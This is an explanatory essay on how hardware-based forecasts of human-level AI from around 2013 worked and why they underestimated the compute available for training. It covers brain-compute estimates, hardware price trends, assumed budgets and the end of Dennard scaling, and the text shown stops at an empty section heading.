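# Why hardware-based AI forecasts from around 2013 misjudged the compute available for training

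## How a hardware-based AI forecast is calculated

A hardware-based AI forecast estimates when AI will reach a milestone, usually the ability to do what a human brain does, by working out when enough computing power will become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind, and the approach was familiar by 2013. It is attractive partly because it relies on something people can measure. Computing has been getting cheaper since the 1940s, and the records are fairly good, but nobody can measure how close researchers are to understanding intelligence.

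There is more disagreement about how much the hardware matters. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies the timing of advanced AI, described two extremes. If the brain runs on simple algorithmic ideas, human-level AI might follow almost as soon as somebody can afford the hardware. If the brain has big algorithmic secrets, the date when the hardware becomes affordable means very little. Grace thought most possibilities lie between these extremes, so the date is informative but not decisive.

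### The three steps

The calculation itself is short:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power, in operations per second.
2. Take the current price of hardware and extrapolate its fall.
3. Choose a budget, and read off the year in which that budget buys a machine as fast as the brain.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used a version of this calculation. It started with a supercomputer that performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Speed had to double about six times to reach the lower of two estimates of the brain's computing power, which gave a date between 2004 and 2008. The paper allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get such a machine.

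Forecasters have mostly estimated the brain's computing power in one of two ways. Some multiply the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the operations per signal. Others start with nervous tissue whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scale up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed both methods and warned readers to treat all such estimates as tentative. When Grace priced several of them at 2015 rates, the hardware to run a brain cost from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour.

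A spread like that looks fatal to the whole exercise, but the arithmetic softens it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) puts the method in one formula:

T = log_R (H / C)

Here C is the speed a dollar buys today, H is the speed a dollar must buy before a machine can match the brain at an acceptable price, R is the yearly growth factor (1.16 if a dollar buys 16% more each year), and T is the wait in years. AI Impacts took human labour to cost very roughly $100 an hour. Hardware that costs the same per hour and lasts three years would cost $2.6 million up front, so H is the brain's estimated speed divided by $2.6 million. With a range of values for each quantity, T came out between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future.

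Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date only by the time that prices take to fall tenfold. If that is four years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 12. Changing the assumed budget has the same kind of effect. Moravec had assumed that a machine with human-like performance would make economic sense only at about $1,000. Grace thought that someone would build one by the time it cost $1 million, and that change alone brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. An error in the growth rate matters more because it changes the length of the whole wait. A thousandfold shortfall takes 12 years to close if hardware improves tenfold every four years, but 30 to 48 years if each tenfold improvement takes 10 to 16.

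### Operations and operations per second

The brain estimate in these forecasts is a speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores roughly as in scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is easy to confuse with FLOP, which measures the total number of operations.

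Total operations (FLOP) are related to operations per second (FLOP/s) as distance is to speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 10^15 × 86,400 operations, a little under 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) uses that amount as its unit, calls it a petaflop/s-day, and compares it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time.

Older texts write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which is easily mistaken for a plural, and several early forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is not a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters for this purpose. Grace used an empirical rule to convert Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a third of the instruction count. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, a factor of three shifts the forecast by about two years.

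A more serious limitation, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that a computer needs more than arithmetic speed. If it lacks the memory to hold the data, or cannot move the data to the arithmetic units quickly enough, those units sit idle.

### Moore's law and what a dollar buys

For the second step, many forecasters used Moore's law, which originally described the number of components on a chip, not the chip's speed or price. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

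Clock speed is a different quantity, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Price-performance, also distinct, is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Forecasters need it to predict when a given budget will suffice. People used one name for all these quantities because they rose together for decades, as smaller transistors switched faster and manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip for the same money.

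Bostrom's paper is a good example, partly because Bostrom noticed the problem. The main text describes Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In a note, Bostrom acknowledges that the original claim was about density, but says that the distinction had not mattered much so far and that the term would be better applied to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom adds that these measures might diverge in future, and that the relevant one is how much computing power, say, $100 million could buy.

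Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber showed in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speed stopped following its exponential trend in 2004, when heat became the obstacle, while transistors per chip and computations per dollar kept climbing. Kurzweil had published a projection of clock speed to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, and actual speeds fell well short of it. The amount of memory a dollar bought was still growing, but more slowly than before. Anyone who extrapolated "Moore's law" in those years therefore had to say which trend they meant. After 2004, a forecaster who chose clock speed would have predicted much slower progress than one who chose price-performance.

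### Running a system and training one

A machine as fast as the brain could run a brain-like system, but someone would first have to produce that system. In present-day AI, producing a system takes vastly more computation than using it once.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Developers train it by running it on many examples and adjusting the connections. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself during training.

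For language models the ratio follows from a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group fills in its database of AI models. Passing one token (a word or a fragment of one) through a network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the connections takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs six operations per connection for every token, against two for running:

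training compute ≈ 6 × connections × training tokens

The training data for modern language models is on the order of 10 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of passing it through the model, so the full training run takes about 30 trillion times the computation of passing a single token through.

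The older forecasts mostly estimated when hardware could run an AI rather than train one. For some, this was not an oversight, because they concerned whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of one particular brain. An emulation needs no training because the scanned brain has already done its learning. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) multiplied computing power per dollar by a project's budget, and set the hardware date at the point when the result was enough to run one emulation in real time. The model included scanning the brain and interpreting the scan as separate delays, but did not assign them any computing requirement.

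Bostrom expected a machine with the right learning rules to learn as a child does, from adults and from its surroundings. Such a machine would learn by running, so it would need to run only as fast as a brain. Bostrom also considered backpropagation, then the usual method of training artificial networks, but judged that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. This judgement turned out to be wrong, as developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections. The error mattered because training them this way takes a huge amount of computation.

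Carlsmith notes that because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, a forecast that includes the computation needed for training begins to quantify the software problem. Earlier forecasts had to cover that problem with a guess about neuroscience (about fifteen years, in Bostrom's case). Training compute grew 10 billion-fold from 2010 to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, far more than Moore's law would have suggested.

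### Training compute as a product of four factors

To find out where that growth came from, it helps to write training compute as a product:

**training compute = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × seconds of training**

This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any training run, whatever the chips or methods, as long as "spending" means the purchase price of the hardware the run occupies.

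In a hypothetical example, a company buys 1,000 chips at $25,000 each, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The company spends $25 million and gets 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, so the cluster has a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s. Real training runs never reach the peak. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so a 90-day run, which lasts about 7.8 million seconds, uses about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

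The chip in the example is close to a real one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 with 16-bit numbers. The cluster in the example is small by recent standards. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips of similar peak speed for 90 to 165 days.

Utilisation is the least certain of the factors, because developers often do not publish it. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, with the rest lost while chips wait for memory or for the network between them. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainties about the brain. Even a chip running at its full peak would gain only a factor of two or three, so utilisation cannot explain growth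 of many orders of magnitude.

The training run in the example costs much less than $25 million, because the company still owns its chips after the 90 days. If it had rented them for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, the range that Denain and Wu assume, the 2.16 million chip-hours would have cost between $3.2 million and $6.5 million. Developers also pay for computation beyond the final run. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs for released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

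The three-step method uses only half of the identity. It multiplies spending by FLOP/s per dollar to get the speed a project can buy, which Sandberg compared with the brain. That comparison leaves out utilisation and training time because running a system in real time has no end date. Both matter a great deal when the target is a total number of operations. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. A single chip in the example has that peak speed, but even running at that speed it would need almost a hundred years to perform the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of the training run.

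The forecasts of around 2013 erred differently on different factors of this product, rather than being too cautious about all of them. Some hardware forecasts were too optimistic. By 2017, AI Impacts estimated that hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, slower than the longer-term rate of tenfold every four years.

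## What forecasters assumed about prices and budgets

The forecasters worked much harder on the price of computing than on a project's budget. Several fitted curves to decades of price data and worried about which machines to include. They mostly picked a round number for the budget and justified it in a sentence or two. Some tried more than one number, but none let the budget grow over time.

Six forecasts from 1998 to 2015 show the range of assumptions. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) was the first. He returned to the question in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), which went online in 2009 and is often cited with that date. Kurzweil set out an estimate in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and gave a short version in *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005). Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) priced an emulation at several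 levels of biological detail, and Sandberg built a probabilistic model on that work in 2014. Grace's *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (April 2015) recalculated most of these estimates at then-current prices.

| Forecast | Brain's computing power | Price trend | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | Doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s | $1,000 | 2020s |
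| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second | Semiconductor industry projections | $1,000 | About 2020 for hardware, 2029 for AI |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | Tenfold every 6.4 years (ordinary computers) or 3.7 years (supercomputers) | $1 million, with $1 billion as a variant | 2042–2087 or 2019–2044 |
| Moravec in Scientific American, 2008 | 100 million MIPS | The "present pace" | A home computer, about $1,000 | 20 to 30 years away |
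| Sandberg, 2014 | Random, centred near 10^22 FLOP/s | S-shaped curve | Random, $1 million to $1 billion | Median 2064 |
| Grace, 2015 | 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s | Tenfold every four years | About $1 million, or $100 an hour | Already past, up to 2055 |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because most are estimates of when the hardware would become affordable, while Sandberg's median also includes the time needed to scan a brain and interpret the scan.

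### Moravec and Kurzweil: a brain for $1,000

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

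Moravec checked the estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of a brain's power to chess. This check is loose, since a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

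The assumed budget affected the forecast date more than the other assumptions did. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough to match a brain. With a supercomputer's budget, the forecast would have been about 2008. Moravec rejected that budget because he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of people were available for much less. Supercomputers were more valuable for other work, mostly physical simulations. He therefore expected AI to arrive only when enough computing power to match a brain cost about $1,000, which put the date in the 2020s.

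This reasoning treats an AI as a single worker who has to earn back the price of one machine. But in the same article, Moravec noted that people have to learn individually, whereas a robot's learning can be copied. He predicted that large computers "at the factory" would process the training data and pass the results to many cheaper robots. The factory machine might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer. If the robot's computer cost $1,000, the factory machine would cost about $1 million at the same price per instruction, and the maker could spread that cost over every robot sold. Moravec described the economics of training quite well in 1998, but did not use them to set the forecast's budget.

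The 2008 article kept the estimate of 100 million MIPS. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, so they needed to become 10,000 times faster, which Moravec thought would take 20 or 30 years. That implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s. Grace thought the forecast had slipped because cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, but knew of no evidence for such a slowdown. However, the passage in Scientific American seems to describe a shift from falling prices to rising speeds. Before 1990, robot-controlling computers had stayed at around 1 MIPS while their price fell from millions of dollars to thousands. After 1990, their price fell less but their speed rose about 10,000-fold, so growth in computing power per dollar did not slow.

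Kurzweil also assumed a budget of $1,000. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10^16 calculations per second, which, by the semiconductor industry's projections, would cost $1,000 by around 2020. He told Forbes that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer already ran at 10^14 in 2005, so assuming a supercomputer's budget would again have given a much earlier date.

Kurzweil did include growth in spending, but he used it to date the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability that he expected around 2045, not to estimate what one AI project could afford. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, the world was spending more than $10^11 a year on computation, and Kurzweil expected this to reach $10^12 by 2030. If $1,000 bought 10^17 calculations per second by then, each year's new machines would add 10^26, about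 as much as all living human brains together. The tenfold rise in spending over 25 years is a little under 10% a year, and it covers everything the world spends on computers.

### Sandberg and Bostrom: a million dollars or a billion

Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful about how much the answer depended on the assumptions. Their report, which followed a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, lists computing requirements for levels of detail from simplified neurons to individual molecules. For example, a simulation of the electrical activity inside each neuron would divide the brain's cells into about 10^15 compartments, spend 1,000 operations on each and update them 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. The three levels that workshop participants thought most plausible needed 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. A simulation of single molecules needed 10^43 FLOP/s, which they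 expected no earlier than the 22nd century.

The forecasters gave two dates for each level because they used two price trends. Speed per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. With $1 million to spend, the 10^22 simulation would become possible in 2068 on the first trend and 2033 on the second. A note under the table corrected the dates for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, a budget of the size that later mattered, making them 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 years earlier on the second.

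The supercomputer dates in the optimistic column are given for a $1 million budget but appear to assume a $100 million project. Sandberg and Bostrom calibrated the trend on Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that cost about $100 million and ran at a little over 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. By their price formula, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s that year. Yet the table, with a footnote on Roadrunner, gives 2008 as the year when $1 million buys 10^15 FLOP/s, and the later dates also fit a starting point of one whole Roadrunner. Under the formula, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s around 2026, but the table gives 2019.

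The 3.7-year trend is questionable too. It comes from the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by speed and doesn't include prices. Sandberg and Bostrom explained the fast growth partly by the rising number of processors in each machine. If buyers were also paying more for each machine, the trend reflects bigger budgets as well as cheaper computing. AI Impacts later estimated that top supercomputers cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s in 2017, compared with nearly $100 for Roadrunner. This is roughly a tenfold improvement every six years, close to the trend for ordinary computers.

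Sandberg and Bostrom also included a footnote about graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. In 2008, people were debating whether consumer GPUs delivered a billion FLOP/s for about $0.20. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for ordinary computers gives about $430 for the same performance in 2007. If the GPU figure was right and an emulation could run on such chips, the difference of about 2,000-fold equaled about 21 years of progress on the slower trend. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the gain could be several orders of magnitude, but left it out of their forecast dates.

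### Sandberg's model step by step

The 2014 model dealt with uncertainty by running the calculation 100,000 times with random inputs. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo simulation. For each scenario, Sandberg's program did the following:

1. It picked a level of biological detail at random, centred on detailed simulation of the electrical activity in neurons. This fixed the computing speed required, C.
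2. It picked a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. The distribution was log-uniform, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million was as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. It drew a random sample from historical price data, with some data points repeated and others missing, and fitted an S-shaped curve, M(t), to the computing speed a dollar would buy in year t. An S-shaped curve rises roughly exponentially at first and later levels off.
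4. It found the first year in which M(t) × B reached C. This was the hardware date.
5. It picked a starting date for serious research within the next 30 years, then added one random delay for scanning, centred on ten years, and another with a much wider spread for the neuroscience.
6. It took the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation.

In version 1.2 of the paper, the median date for achieving emulation was 2064, assuming it is feasible. A quarter of the successful scenarios came before 2053, and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, the hardware never became good enough because the price curve levelled off too soon.

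The median budget in this model is about $32 million, the midpoint between $1 million and $1 billion on a logarithmic scale. More importantly, the distribution of budgets is the same in every year. Projects in 2090 have no more money than projects in 2020, even though computing is vastly cheaper by then and an emulation might be worth a great deal.

Assuming a constant budget distorts a forecast more than assuming one that is too low but grows at the right rate, because the error increases over time. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years and budgets grow tenfold every ten, the computing speed a project can buy grows tenfold every three and a third years. A forecaster who holds budgets constant would expect that growth to take five years, and so would overestimate the wait for any given speed by half. Sandberg did say that data on research funding could improve the model's treatment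 of budgets.

The shape of the price curve mattered even more. When Sandberg fitted a pure exponential to the same data instead of an S-shaped curve, the median moved 51 years later, from 2064 to 2115. The exponential followed the average rate of progress over the whole century and missed the faster improvement after 2000. The S-shaped curve captured that improvement and levelled off only later, so it gave an earlier median even though an exponential never levels off. Both curves fitted the past data reasonably well.

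The economist Robin Hanson read an earlier version of the paper and praised the attempt, but objected to two of its assumptions. He mainly objected to the assumption that the price of computing would soon stop falling for good, while artificial hardware was still far more expensive than a brain, though he could accept that the price would one day fall more slowly. He also pointed out that a project's funding never grows in the model, which seems to imply that economic growth stops as well.

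The median of 2059 that Hanson quoted comes from versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the paper, which used price data from the economist William Nordhaus. It is sometimes mistaken for the paper's final result. With the Nordhaus data, 51% of scenarios never got adequate hardware, so Hanson's first complaint applied more to the version Hanson read than to version 1.2. The run with a pure exponential removes the levelling off but makes the median later. Hanson's point about funding holds up better, though budgets growing in line with the economy would not have changed the date much. At 3% a year, a budget grows about 4.4-fold in 50 years, which brings the hardware date forward by some three years if computing gets ten times cheaper every five. Budgets had to grow much faster than the economy to move the date a lot, and they later did.

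### Grace: a million dollars, or a hundred dollars an hour

Grace explained the choice of budget more clearly than most. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker earning about $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million, so Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time it cost that much. Moravec's limit of $1,000 seemed much too strict, because a $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that.

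Grace assumed that one FLOP/s cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour in 2015, which put the price of a brain's worth of hardware between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. Moravec's estimate gave $3, Kurzweil's gave $1,000, and Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels gave $100,000, $1 billion and, for the most demanding, $1 trillion. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the hardware would compete with a worker on $100 an hour by about 2019 on Kurzweil's estimate, and by about 2027, 2043 and 2055 on the three levels. On Moravec's estimate, it had become cheaper than such a worker in about 2009.

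Since 2009 had passed without human-level AI, either matching the brain took more computing power than Moravec thought or hardware alone was not enough. Grace concluded that if people could be sure hardware had passed the brain's computing power without producing human-level AI, they could rule out the view that hardware is all that matters.

AI Impacts also tried to estimate the cost of hardware that matches the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. It measured communication in traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer can follow the links in a large network. Its *Costs of human-level hardware* reported that equivalent hardware by this measure cost $200 million to $7 billion in 2015, a far narrower range than the one for FLOP/s. AI Impacts assumed that the four-year rate applied to communication as well, in which case the cost would fall to $1 million between about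 2024 and 2030.

Grace's budget was a thousand times Moravec's, but both assume that the buyer pays for one machine that does one person's work. If training is the expensive step and the developer can run many copies of the result, the sensible upper limit on spending is closer to what all the copies will earn. A developer who expected 1,000 copies to be worth $1 million each could justify spending $1 billion on training.

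### Where the price data came from

The price trends look better supported, because several data series show that the computing speed a dollar could buy grew tenfold about every five years after the 1940s. However, much of the data came from Moravec, so the series are only partly independent.

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) covered 187 devices, from manual calculation and Victorian adding machines to personal computers. The study was inspired by Moravec's work and started with Moravec's data, but Nordhaus found errors in it and set about checking the figures against original sources. To compare such different machines, he linked several measures, rating early calculators on how fast they added, mid-century computers on a mix of operations, and modern ones on standard test programs. He disliked raw MIPS because one instruction can do much more work than another, and compared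 using it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

In the 2001 version of the paper, which Sandberg used first, Nordhaus found average growth of 55% a year from 1940, or tenfold in a little over five years. Growth was uneven, at less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. Forecasters could therefore have reached different predictions from the same data, depending on whether they used the long-run average or the latest two decades.

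For version 1.2, Sandberg switched to a MIPS-per-dollar series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. Most of that series also came from Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended it to 2014 with prices and speeds from hardware review sites. They warned that the exponential growth they found might not last, partly because of "dark silicon", the share of a chip that must stay switched off to avoid overheating.

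AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared these series with two others. In the series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended, speed per dollar grew tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014. But AI Impacts noticed a sharp decline in the last few years of the data, and the series seemed to include only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. Sandberg and Bostrom used data on ordinary computers collected by the computer scientist John McCallum. Those data were more independent of Moravec, but they also covered CPUs. The fourth source was a Wikipedia table that switched from CPUs to GPUs in later years. It showed tenfold growth every three years after 1997, but AI Impacts considered it dubious and could not confirm its figure for 2015.

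Relying on CPUs was reasonable for a price history that begins in the 1940s, because GPUs didn't exist for most of that period, but it was less suitable for predicting how much computation an AI project could buy. By 2017, AI Impacts found that GPUs were substantially cheaper than CPUs for the same arithmetic, so a series based on CPUs could be accurate for those machines and still leave out the cheapest computation available.

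### The slowdown that AI Impacts found in 2017

In 2015, AI Impacts still used a tenfold improvement every four years, and Grace's dates depend on that rate. The slower rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years comes from a later investigation. AI Impacts added the result to its page on long-term trends, which it had first posted in March 2015, so it is easy to misdate.

AI Impacts (2017) looked only at the previous several years, which turned out to be harder than studying a century. A long-term trend is still visible when prices and speeds are wrong by a factor of ten, but an error that large hides whatever happened in the last five years. AI Impacts also found that different sources used different tests, sometimes without explanation, and that many machines had no clear release price.

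The researchers used two sets of data. The first combined release prices with the theoretical peak speeds of GPUs and similar processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Speed per dollar had grown by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold gain. The second came from Passmark, a company that tests hardware and records prices. To avoid unusual bargains and errors, they tracked a chip near the top of Passmark's value ranking, but not the best one. Value at that rank doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in about 12. Neither set showed progress slowing further between 2011 and 2017.

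Grace (2017) presented the result as tentative. The long-run trends used different measures from the new data, and the new prices did not line up neatly with the older series. Many were much lower than an extrapolation of past trends, even though they were falling more slowly. Grace suggested that the conversions between measures might be wrong, or that there had been an unrecorded burst of faster progress in between.

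The choice of 32-bit arithmetic also affects the result. In the same data, speed per dollar on 64-bit numbers had not improved for five years and had even fallen. AI Impacts disregarded the 64-bit trend, guessing that manufacturers were sacrificing 64-bit performance to improve performance on the shorter numbers their customers used. If so, the measured rate of progress depended on which arithmetic chip designers favoured at the time. The same problem affected later measurements when designers turned to even shorter numbers for neural networks.

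If ordinary GPU prices fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, the first of Grace's three dates for Sandberg and Bostrom's levels moves from 2027 to somewhere between 2045 and 2063, and the last moves from 2055 into the next century. A forecaster who had known this trend in 2013 but still assumed a fixed budget would have predicted less computing power for AI projects than Grace did, and so would have underestimated it by even more.

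### Doubts about the whole method

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) questioned an argument they found in the work of Moravec and others. The argument was that hardware as powerful as the brain will become cheap within several decades, that the software will probably follow within about two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. They focused on the second step, because having powerful hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to write the software.

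Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk, reports that better hardware had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had grown far less. The summary suggests that progress may have depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year might achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

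They also worked out how much hardware would be available when human-level AI arrives under each view. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the right ideas. By the time researchers find them, there is far more computing power than one AI needs, and people can run many copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg called this a hardware overhang. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first such AI will run on about as much computing power as researchers can afford, perhaps a future equivalent of a leading supercomputer or of Google's servers. That budget is much larger than the $1,000 or $1 million in the other forecasts, and it came from researchers who doubted that hardware was the main obstacle.

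The sceptics were right to criticise forecasts that treated cheap hardware as nearly sufficient. The weakness in their argument was that it separated hardware from software, when training lets computation partly replace the insights that programmers lack. Moravec had already noticed in 1998 that learning became more important as machines got faster. Programs that read printed text used hand-made rules when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and learned from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

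In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) gave hardware extrapolation very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and good algorithms could make up for weak hardware, or vice versa. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survived in the wild as a bee does. Muehlhauser also thought operations per second was too narrow a measure, because better algorithms and more specialised chips could matter a lot without changing it much.

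The hardware forecasts agreed fairly well with surveys of experts, many of whom expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Muehlhauser was not much reassured by this, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been famous for years and the experts might have got their dates from them. His own 70% confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years.

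In the same study, Muehlhauser recalled that in May 2013 he had listed several events that could disrupt any long-range AI forecast, including an end to Moore's law and "a tipping point in development incentives". By 2015, he thought one could argue that the tipping point had been happening just as the list appeared. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had explained that such a tipping point comes when a technology, such as speech recognition, becomes good enough to sell. Even a small improvement is then worth a lot of money, so companies invest more, which leads to further improvements. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

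## Why clock speeds stalled and what engineers expected next

Muehlhauser had good reason to include an end to Moore's law on his 2013 list. Chip engineers had explained why clock speeds stalled in 2004 even though transistors kept shrinking, and many expected worse problems to follow. Anyone who believed their warnings would have predicted slower growth in computing power than the long-run price trends implied.

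### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors ran faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. It follows from a formula for the power that a circuit uses as it switches:

**power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Capacitance is the amount of electric charge needed to raise the circuit's voltage by a given amount, and frequency is how often the circuit switches. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size, a typical step between generations of chips, and lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well:

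1. The transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance falls to 0.7.
3. It switches faster, so the frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.
4. The power it uses falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half.

Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The new chip has twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and needs no extra cooling.

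If the voltage stays fixed, the last step becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, which is about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before, but there are twice as many of them, so the power per square millimetre doubles. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), designers can then run only half of the new chip at the higher frequency if they want to keep the heat constant. That half does the old chip's work 1.4 times faster, whereas the industry was used to a nearly threefold gain.

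### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that blocks the rest. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold.

Threshold voltages used to be around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, so designers could lower the threshold and supply voltages together for many years. But cutting the threshold from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about 100,000, and by the time chips had features of 90 nanometres, leakage was adding noticeably to their power use. Lowering only the supply voltage would have slowed the transistors, because their speed depends on the margin between that voltage and the threshold.

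The National Research Council committee doubted that new materials would help much. Any device that controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier leaks in the same way, and the best exotic transistor in one comparison gained only about a factor of two at the same power. The committee thought a fundamentally different device would take at least a decade to reach mass production.

Designers had also made the problem worse in the 1990s by raising clock speeds faster than transistors were improving, which they did by doing less work in each cycle. At the end of the 1980s, a cycle lasted 60 to 90 times as long as the delay of a basic logic circuit, but by 2003 or 2004 it lasted only 12 to 25 times as long. This greatly increased power use. After allowing for better transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times faster than its i486 but used 23 times the power. Air cooling can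 remove about 130 watts from a chip, and processors were approaching that limit.

Clock speeds hit a ceiling of about 3 billion cycles per second (3 GHz) in 2004, according to *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2013), a study of supercomputer technology for Sandia National Laboratories. *Lecture 15*, a set of university slides by Gropp, puts the practical limit at around 4 GHz since 2006. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to build several processors, or cores, on one chip.

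### What the National Research Council expected

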